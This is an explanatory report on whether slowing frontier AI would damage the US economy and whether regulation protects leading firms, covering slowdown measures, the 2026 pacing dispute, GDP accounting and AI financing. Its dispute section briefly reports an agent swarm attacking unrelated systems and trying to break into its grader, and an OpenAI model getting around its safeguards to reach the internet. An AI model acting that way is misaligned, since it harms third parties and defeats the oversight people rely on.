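# Would slowing AI development damage the economy, and does AI regulation protect the leading companies?

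## What an AI slowdown would restrict, and the two objections to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In 2026 the heads of several companies doing this work said it should slow down, and some asked governments to help. There are two economic objections to such proposals. One is that a slowdown would reduce investment, jobs and growth. The other is that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. People who take the dangers of AI seriously can still hold either objection.

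### Who builds frontier AI and who supplies the builders

Most proposals for an AI slowdown restrict training models but not running finished ones. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts the data well. In later stages, engineers teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They measure the amount of computation in operations, the single arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Once training ends, the developer can use the model inside the company, sell access to it, or publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model.

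Six of the main American AI companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a White House safety agreement in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia sells the chips, and the other five develop models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres and rent out the computers in them. Money for AI therefore goes from developers to cloud companies, and then to Nvidia and construction firms, so a rule for developers can hurt businesses that never train a frontier model.

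Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Five measures that people call a slowdown

Amodei calls slower capability gains "pacing". Developers keep training models but take longer between advances. One tool is a waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his proposal for a law that would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. That rule alone would not stop them from selling the model in the meantime.

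A cap on training computation limits the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. Researchers could still try to improve models by finding methods that get more out of the same number of operations.

A full pause stops frontier training for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The idea has been around since at least 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

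If AI models needed approval before release, a developer could train any model it liked but would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing it to the public. Amodei asked for something close to this in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his call for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research and development.

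A halt to data-centre construction restricts buildings but not AI models. Its supporters often argue mainly from local and environmental concerns, with AI safety as a secondary reason or not a reason at all. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

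These measures differ a good deal in what they touch:

| Measure | Research | Investment | Use of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower capability gains | Work on capabilities slows; safety research continues | No direct limit; companies may order chips later, or fewer of them | No effect |
| Cap on training computation | Rules out the largest training runs; leaves work on better methods | Weakens the case for the largest training sites; leaves demand from users | No effect |
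| Full pause | Stops frontier training; safety research on finished models can continue | No direct limit, but a strong reason to postpone orders, and stronger the longer the pause lasts | No effect, unless the rule also covers sales |
| Approval before release | Continues inside the company | No direct limit; revenue from new models comes later | No effect, unless the regulator also reviews models already on sale |
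| Halt to data-centre construction | Continues on existing chips, which become scarcer | Stops new building outright | Continues, but a shortage of computers limits growth |

Only the construction halt restricts investment directly, while the other four affect it by changing what companies expect. Companies pay for data centres today partly because they expect to train and sell better models in them later, so a rule that delays those models gives them a reason to build less. It is hard to predict how strong that reason would be, because the same data centres also serve customers of existing models.

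### The dispute of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve the capabilities of its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical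 levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to make the models safer.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
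2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei called some forms of this "legally challenging", since competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down, and said that they would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

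Under his proposal, companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Two of his main competitors supported him the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said they shared his concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Altman added that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from selling shares to the public until at least 2027. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, disagreed, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

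President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated, blamed them on unnamed "negative forces", and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote instead that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He also told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack carried out with their products would expose them to enormous liability claims.

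The administration's alternative was self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump that day ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
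- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members oversees all of it.

The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord adopted the checking that Amodei had asked for but not the pacing, since none of its four layers limits how fast a company may proceed. On the same day, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

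Amodei named five principles for a federal law in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Parekh notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
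2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models and can block both a release and training inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The step that Anthropic took voluntarily in September becomes a duty for every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.
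5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reaches certain levels of capability, the law blocks its training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last principle goes further than the September essay. Pacing in general does not halt training, but under this rule the government could halt a particular company's training run until its safety work caught up. Of the five measures above, Amodei now wants slower capability gains and approval before release, and he would extend the approval requirement to training. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

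Amodei also set limits on what the companies would get in return. He wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passage on liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Keeping companies liable answers part of Sacks's charge, because the law would not shield them from lawsuits, though a company that slows down may still cause fewer of the harms that lead to lawsuits.

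Anthropic took some steps without waiting for Congress. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

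Some critics think all this is far too little. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop outright, calculates that if a loss of control is six generations of models away, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay it by 84 days.

The stricter alternative in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently forbid systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced AI", which its sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed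 and had issued clear rules. This condition has no deadline, so the pause would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the department.

Afterwards, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a developer would have to submit its plans before building an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill thus combines three of the five measures. It imposes a pause, which acts as a temporary cap on computation because smaller systems are exempt, and then requires approval before release. The bill may also affect models already on the market, since any company that sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

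### The premises of each objection

The objection from economic damage runs as follows:

1. Spending on AI holds up economic growth.
2. A slowdown would cut that spending.
3. Nothing else would replace it.
4. The loss would exceed whatever the slowdown gained.

Politicians seldom make the argument this fully. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown", but Sanders is an opponent describing Trump's motives. In September, Trump and Johnson spoke mostly about losing to China. That is a separate argument about national power, though losing the lead would probably cost money too.

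The objection needs all four premises. If AI spending adds little to growth, cutting it does little harm, and if investors would put the money into housing or factories instead, much of the harm disappears. Whether a slowdown would cut spending depends heavily on the measure. A halt to data-centre construction would do so almost by definition, but it is much less obvious that a waiting period of a few weeks would. The last premise covers more than this year's construction. The losses include the later growth that better AI might have brought, and the gains include the prevention of any disasters, such as the one that Amodei fears. Someone who thinks such a disaster is likely will reject that premise even if the other three are correct.

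The objection that regulation is a competitive weapon has four premises of its own:

1. The leading companies are seeking the rules.
2. The rules would burden their rivals more than themselves.
3. The leaders would gain as a result.
4. The public would not.

Economists call part of this regulatory capture, which happens when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Another part is raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' costs rise by more than one's own. Amodei writes that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture before.

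Karpf (2026) describes the commercial context for the suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down while it was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It went public on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and raised a record $81 billion. A suspicious reader will also notice Amodei's remark in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks's complaint about liability is different. He accused the companies of protecting themselves from lawsuits, which would be self-interested but would not shut anyone out of the market.

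A rule that sincere people asked for can still burden a small company more than a large one, so the argument does not depend on bad faith. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends largely on who counts as a rival: another developer at the frontier, a start-up too small for the rules to cover, or a publisher of open-weight models. The premise about the public also needs separate support, because a safety rule can enrich the companies that asked for it and still be worth having.

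One objection implies that AI companies would spend less, and the other that the largest of them would do better. Both can be true if a slowdown shrinks the whole market while the leaders' share of it grows.

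## What data-centre spending adds to the economy

The belief that American growth depends on AI spending comes mostly from a simple subtraction. Government statisticians measure growth as the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, and publish how much each kind of spending contributed to that change. Subtracting the contribution of computers, software and data centres from total growth usually leaves very little.

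Harvard economist Jason Furman made the best-known calculation of this kind in September 2025. He found that investment in data centres and information-processing technology supplied 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of that year, and that without it GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%, according to Fortune (2025). A blog post, MishTalk's *AI Provided Nearly All the GDP Growth in the First Quarter*, attributes 1.52 of the 2.0 points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 76%, to AI-related spending. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the contribution at 0.97 point for the first three quarters of 2025, which CFO Dive compares with 0.81 point from technology investment in 2000, during the internet boom. Such figures lead easily to the claim in the headline of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* that the United States could "be in a recession"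 without data centres.

Furman warned against that reading. He thought other industries would have grown more without the AI boom, perhaps enough to make up about half of the difference. The subtraction is correct as accounting, but it is a poor guide to what the economy would lose, because it mishandles imports and leaves out what the workers and money now going into data centres would otherwise produce.

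### Imports

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the first three terms count everything that people in the country buy, wherever it comes from, while GDP is meant to measure only what the country makes.

Suppose an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $100 million, and GDP stays where it was. If the company cancels the order, both entries disappear and GDP again stays where it was. The popular subtraction removes the investment but leaves the imports in place, so it records a loss of $100 million that never happens. (American firms do earn something from installing the servers, and that part belongs in GDP.)

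Three economists at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to economic growth, then adjusted for net trade in computer equipment (Soto, Thieu and Allen, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026). They estimate that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without subtracting the 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, the estimate would have been about 1.2 points, or more than half of all growth instead of about a third.

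Even a third is probably too high. The national accounts have no line for AI, so these categories also include ordinary office computers and software that has little to do with it. The net figure also varies from quarter to quarter because companies import much more equipment in some quarters than in others. Soto and colleagues describe their series as an approximation based on strong assumptions.

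Furman returned to the question in November 2026 with a more careful method. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts total spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Companies would have bought some of this without an AI boom, so he counts only spending above the trend of 2015 to 2022. The excess began in mid-2024 and had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that companies import 75% of it:

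- Imported: 1.3% × 0.75 = about 1.0% of GDP, which adds nothing.
- Produced in the United States: 1.3% × 0.25 = about 0.3% of GDP.

The 75% is an average of very different items:

| Spending of $100 on | Goes to imports | Stays in US production |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | about $90 | about $10 |
| Communications equipment | about $80 | about $20 |
| Data-centre construction | about $10 | about $90 |

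This estimate depends on the average import share. Furman thinks the trade data may point to a higher share, and at 90% the direct contribution would shrink to 0.13% of GDP. There is also a case for a lower share. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, with two-thirds spent on computing equipment and one-third on property and power. Applying Furman's import shares for computers and construction to that mix gives an import share of about 63% and a direct contribution of almost 0.5% of GDP. The plausible range is wide in relative terms, but all of it is far below what the popular subtraction implies.

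### Crowding out

In September 2026 a reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and tank the economy, leaving politicians no choice but to keep racing. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that people who worry about this are usually doing partial equilibrium analysis, which changes one thing and holds the rest of the economy fixed. In a market economy, the rest adjusts. If companies stopped building data centres, electricians, cement and savings would become available to other businesses at lower prices, and some of those businesses would expand. He suspects that partial equilibrium reasoning led the Trump administration to side so openly with the AI industry.

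A boom in one industry can also take resources away from others, which economists call crowding out. There are signs that data centres are doing this. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, complained they could not hire heating and air-conditioning technicians because data centres were taking all of them.

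National figures are consistent with this. Furman reports that private investment in everything other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, cost-adjusted spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%. Spending on factories fell by 22%, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell by 13%. Housing has also been weak. Horwich explains that investment in data centres pushes interest rates up, but that lower investment in housing has offset this for now (*How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Minneapolis Fed, 2026).

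Data centres are not necessarily the cause of these declines. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, attributes inflation to tariffs and geopolitical conflicts as well as AI demand, and high inflation keeps interest rates up whatever its source. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Williams describes a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and spending by wealthy households support growth while house-building and other construction weaken. Some of the weakness in construction would have occurred even without data-centre spending.

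Holding everything else fixed is also misleading when estimating AI's effect on trade. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a Minneapolis Fed study. Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%. By simple accounting, the 2025 goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom. But the boom has not substantially changed the overall trade balance, according to *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (di Giovanni, 2026). The deficit in other goods and services shrank as AI imports surged. Crowding out may explain part of that decline. Tariffs may explain another part, since the government exempted many AI products and the tariffs fell mostly on other imports.

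Resources freed by cancelling a data centre are more likely to find other uses at full employment than in a recession, when the cancellation just adds to the number of builders out of work. In late 2026, the Fed considered the US economy to be at full employment, and inflation was well above its 2% target. Its benchmark interest rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and in late November financial markets expected another quarter-point rise on 9 December, according to Duprey. A central bank that is raising rates to restrain demand can respond to a fall in AI spending by holding or cutting them.

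### Furman's simulation

Furman estimated all of these effects together using FRB/US, the large model of the American economy that the Fed's staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. He ran the model with and without the extra data-centre spending and compared the two paths.

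The extra spending works its way through the model in roughly these steps:

1. The domestic part of the spending raises output and employment, and the people who earn the money spend some of it.
2. Output rises relative to what the economy can sustain (economists call the difference the output gap), and this pushes inflation up.
3. The Fed raises its interest rate. Furman uses the model's default rule, in which the rate responds to inflation and the output gap but moves only part of the way each quarter.
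4. Higher rates reduce house-building and other spending that depends on borrowing, which takes back some of the original gain.

He first modelled the build-out alone, then added the boom in AI shares. Higher share prices make households richer on paper, so they spend more, which is called the wealth effect. The boom is concentrated in a few companies, and seven of them account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched.

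| Case | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build-out alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 point |
| Build-out and stock-market boom, to date | +0.6% | −0.3 point |
| Build-out alone, if spending above trend levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 point |
| Build-out alone, if it keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 point |

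The first row is almost the same as the hand calculation of 1.3% × 0.25, so by late 2026 the extra spending by workers in step 1 and the crowding out in step 4 roughly cancelled out. Imports explain nearly all of the gap between companies' large spending and its small effect on GDP.

These effects are also on the level of GDP, not its yearly growth. The 0.6% built up over a little more than two years, or about a quarter of a point of growth a year. Williams put growth in 2026 at about 2.75%, so on Furman's numbers the economy would have grown at a respectable rate without the AI boom.

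Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gives a much larger figure than Furman's, estimating that business investment and the consumption that comes from rising AI share prices together add more than a percentage point to growth. The institute, a think tank, calls the import share of the investment an open and important question. Like Furman, it considers the added consumption more important than the investment. Furman's estimate seems safer for the investment part because it explicitly accounts for imports and interest rates, though, as he says, it is only one model.

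He left out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new equipment. The simulation therefore covers only the demand effect, the change in output that comes from a change in spending.

### If the spending fell

The model is close to symmetric, so reversing the boom has roughly equal and opposite effects, though they arrive faster. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. With growth near 2.75%, that would be a noticeable slowdown but, in Furman's words, "nothing resembling a recession".

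He does not assume that the symmetry holds, and he treats whether the model's prediction is correct as a separate question. He sees the main risk in the stock market, where a reversal could undo much of the recent growth. There are two reasons to share his doubt. First, people in the simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, which leaves little room for a sudden panic about AI. Second, the companies now rely more on leases, joint ventures and debt, and losses on debt can spread through the economy in ways that the effects of a cancelled server order cannot. The capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was about $97 billion in 2020 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

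Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028, with or without a deliberate slowdown. The forecast reflects doubts about revenue. Vicky Redwood, the firm's chief economic adviser, calculates that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned investment, which she thinks is possible but unlikely (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

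Her estimates of the damage are of the same order as Furman's:

- Rising AI investment added 0.3 percentage point to US growth in 2025, and growth would lose about that much once investment stopped accelerating.
- A 10% fall in investment would then take about 0.1% off GDP.
- The stock-market rally of the past year lifted GDP by about 0.4%, and a sell-off would cause a drag of similar size.

If the largest cloud companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 3% of US GDP, a 10% cut would amount to 0.3% of GDP. With three-quarters of that cut falling on imports, the loss to the domestic economy would be just under 0.1% of GDP.

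Redwood expects slower growth in 2028 "but not a major downturn". She acknowledges that recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, as after the dot-com bust of the early 2000s, but finds that a fall in capital spending has generally not been enough to cause one by itself. Her colleague Neil Shearing adds that American factories made more of the equipment during the dot-com boom than they do now. In another analysis, however, their firm, Capital Economics, expected a shallow recession if an AI bubble burst, and warned that the economy might be more exposed in five to ten years if it came to rely more on technology investment.

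Stephen Brown, the firm's chief North America economist, expects no recession if demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centres take a long time to build, and developers have reason to finish them while businesses and households keep buying the services they will supply. If customers stopped buying too, developers might abandon half-built sites, and spending would fall all at once.

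Much of the loss would fall outside the United States, because much of the equipment is imported. Redwood estimates that growth next year would be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea, compared with 0.3 points in the United States, with a further drag in 2028. Mexico is probably exposed too, since it and Taiwan together account for about half of all US trade in AI-related products, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products*. Estimates of what a slowdown would cost the world should include these losses.

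### Jobs in data centres

Data centres take many workers to build but few to run. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, makes this point in an essay quoted by Axios and uses it to explain how share prices can boom while hiring stays sluggish. The fastest-growing industries do not need much labour. For the same reason, a slowdown would threaten construction jobs first and most. Technicians in finished data centres would keep their jobs as long as customers kept using the machines.

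Furman's results imply a fall in the unemployment rate of 0.1 percentage point, or 0.3 point with the stock-market boom included. In an American labour force of about 170 million, that means about 170,000 fewer people out of work, or about half a million with the boom. These figures are net of jobs lost in house-building and elsewhere because of higher interest rates. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Fed, judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on the labour market so far are small and somewhat mixed. Their assessment covers AI as a whole, including workers whom AI tools may have replaced.

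Groups that favour data centres produce larger estimates. *Data center investment could create half a million jobs, report says* (Chalfant, 2025) describes a study for the ALFA Institute, the technology policy organisation of the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. The study estimated that $100 billion of data-centre construction over five years would create 500,000 jobs directly and indirectly and add $140 billion to GDP, or $1.40 for every dollar spent. A high return is less implausible for construction than for servers, because construction is mostly domestic. But a project can add more than a dollar of GDP per dollar spent only if it employs people and equipment that would otherwise be idle. That is hard to believe when employers in Cedar Rapids can't find air-conditioning technicians.

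*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of data centres on US counties, using data on individual facilities, including their location, size and revenue. According to a Brookings Institution summary in *Hutchins Roundup* (Loa, Parry and colleagues, 2026), data centres increase local economic activity. The study uses a shift-share design, which generally predicts how much each place should gain from a nationwide change, given what the place was like beforehand. This helps to separate the effect of data centres from the tendency to build them where the economy is already growing. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026), contrasts investment, construction work and specialised jobs with the extra demand for electricity, land and grid capacity.

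Data-centre spending can add more to a county's economy than to the country's, because a county can gain workers from elsewhere. If an electrician moves from Ohio to Virginia to work on a data centre, Virginia gains a worker that Ohio loses. In a slowdown this would reverse, and the places that had attracted construction crews would lose them. A few counties could suffer large losses even if the national loss were small.

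### Which slowdowns would cut the spending

Halting data-centre construction would do the most damage to GDP per dollar of spending removed, because about 90 cents of each construction dollar stays in the United States, against 10 cents of each dollar spent on computers. It would also hold back spending on the computers meant for those buildings. Such halts have political support. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes heated opposition to the boom, and EconoTimes reported that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, sought a pause on new construction in November. A halt only on new projects would let crews finish their current work, but stopping work on existing sites would affect them immediately. Brown lists restrictions on data-centre development as a separate risk to his forecast.

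In Furman's simulation, spending falls back to its old trend, which accounts for about 1.2% of GDP out of total spending of 2.5%. This is not quite a worst case, because a very strict halt could also reduce the spending within the trend, although companies would still replace computers in their existing data centres.

The measures that restrict models would affect data-centre spending by changing what companies expect, some much more strongly than others. A cap on training computation would discourage investment in the largest sites most, since training a single leading model can take tens of thousands of connected chips, as Carollo and colleagues note. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days seems unlikely to change many orders for data centres, which take far longer to plan and build, and the chips could serve customers during the wait.

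By contrast, a long pause that put better models two or three years away would lead fewer companies to bet on Redwood's tenfold increase, since the investment plans already assume enormous growth in revenue. Companies would probably cancel plans for new sites first. If developers carried on with the sites already under way, as Brown expects them to while demand holds, spending would fall gradually.

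Redwood thinks rivalry may also keep investment high after the boom, because companies want to stay ahead in a "winner-takes-most" race. If one company slows down alone, its competitors still have that reason to invest, and perhaps a stronger one. A rule that slows every frontier developer weakens that reason for all of them, so it could cut investment more than one company's voluntary delay would.

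A modest fall in AI developers' orders might at first barely reduce output anywhere. Prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen because demand exceeds what factories can make, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation. If AI developers bought somewhat fewer chips, other buyers could buy the chips left over at lower prices.

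Most of the proposed measures would let companies keep selling their existing models, so Brown's condition about demand for AI services could still hold. If a pause also took those models off the market, the condition would fail. Data centres now under construction would lose the customers expected to pay for them, and their developers would have much less reason to finish them.

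## What a fall in AI share prices would do to households and lenders

The economic objection to slowing AI is strongest on share prices and debt. Cancelled server orders cost the United States fairly little, since most servers are imported. But Americans own most of the shares in American AI companies, and their pension funds and insurers have lent money for data centres. If a slowdown persuaded investors that AI would earn much less than they had hoped, households would immediately be poorer, and some lenders might not be repaid in full.

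### The wealth effect

Economists estimate the size of the wealth effect, the change in household spending when share prices move, by multiplying two numbers:

change in yearly spending = change in wealth × spending per dollar of wealth

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute assumes that households cut yearly spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share value they lose. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce yearly spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP.

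In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), Mitra and Rapach, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, apply this approach to the AI boom. They start with data on household wealth, how much of it is in shares, and how much households change their spending for each dollar their shares gain or lose. From these they estimate how total consumption responds to the stock market, and find that the response has become stronger over time. They then ask what would happen if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by 25%, 35% or 50%.

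The index has fallen by more than 25% five times since the middle of the twentieth century. Relative to companies' average earnings over the past ten years, share prices are approaching levels last seen at the peak of the dot-com boom. Mitra and Rapach project falls in consumption that are large by historical standards and big enough to affect the business cycle.

A simpler calculation than theirs gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose that households own $60 trillion of shares, directly and through funds and pensions, that all of these fall in line with the index, and that GDP is $33 trillion. The last two columns use Bivens's 2 cents and a higher figure of 3 cents:

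| Fall in the S&P 500 | Loss of wealth | Fall in yearly spending at 2 cents | As a share of GDP, 2 cents | As a share of GDP, 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 trillion | $120 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | $15 trillion | $300 billion | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 35% | $21 trillion | $420 billion | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 50% | $30 trillion | $600 billion | 1.8% | 2.7% |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A 25% fall in shares would therefore erase about half a year's growth, and a 50% fall could erase most or all of a year's growth. A recession would be likely after a 50% fall if investment also dropped. Furman and Capital Economics get smaller estimates because they assume only that the recent gains disappear.

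The damage to GDP might be smaller than the table shows, because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports and the Fed could cut interest rates. But the table also leaves out the people who lose their jobs because shareholders spend less. They will cut their own spending too, which would add to the damage.

Shareholders' spending matters because people with high incomes account for so much of total spending. Moody's found that the top 10% of earners accounted for half of all spending in the second quarter of 2025, a record (Fortune, 2025). Most Americans would lose little on their own shares, but they could lose work in the restaurants, shops and airlines where richer people spend. Michael Brown, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thinks the economy's dependence on richer people's spending gives central bankers and lawmakers more reason to support the stock market. If he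 is right, politicians may resist an AI slowdown because they fear a market crash, even if they doubt that data centres add much to GDP.

### How companies pay for the build-out

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses. Their investment first exceeded that cash in the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. They have borrowed much of the difference, or found others to own the buildings.

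Van Nieuwerburgh describes the sources of this money, using forecasts from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The bank expected the hyperscalers' extra computing needs to require about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies. About 60% of the total would be equity, meaning money from owners, who have no promise of repayment. The rest would be debt:

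| Kind of debt | Who lends | Expected amount, 2025–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | Investment funds that lend directly to companies and projects | about $800 billion |
| Corporate debt | Buyers of bonds that the companies issue | about $200 billion |
| Structured finance | Investors who buy packaged claims on data-centre income | about $150 billion |

The forecast for corporate debt is already out of date. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). These bonds are safer for lenders than a loan secured on a single data centre,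 because a company as profitable as Microsoft or Alphabet must repay them whatever happens to any one site.

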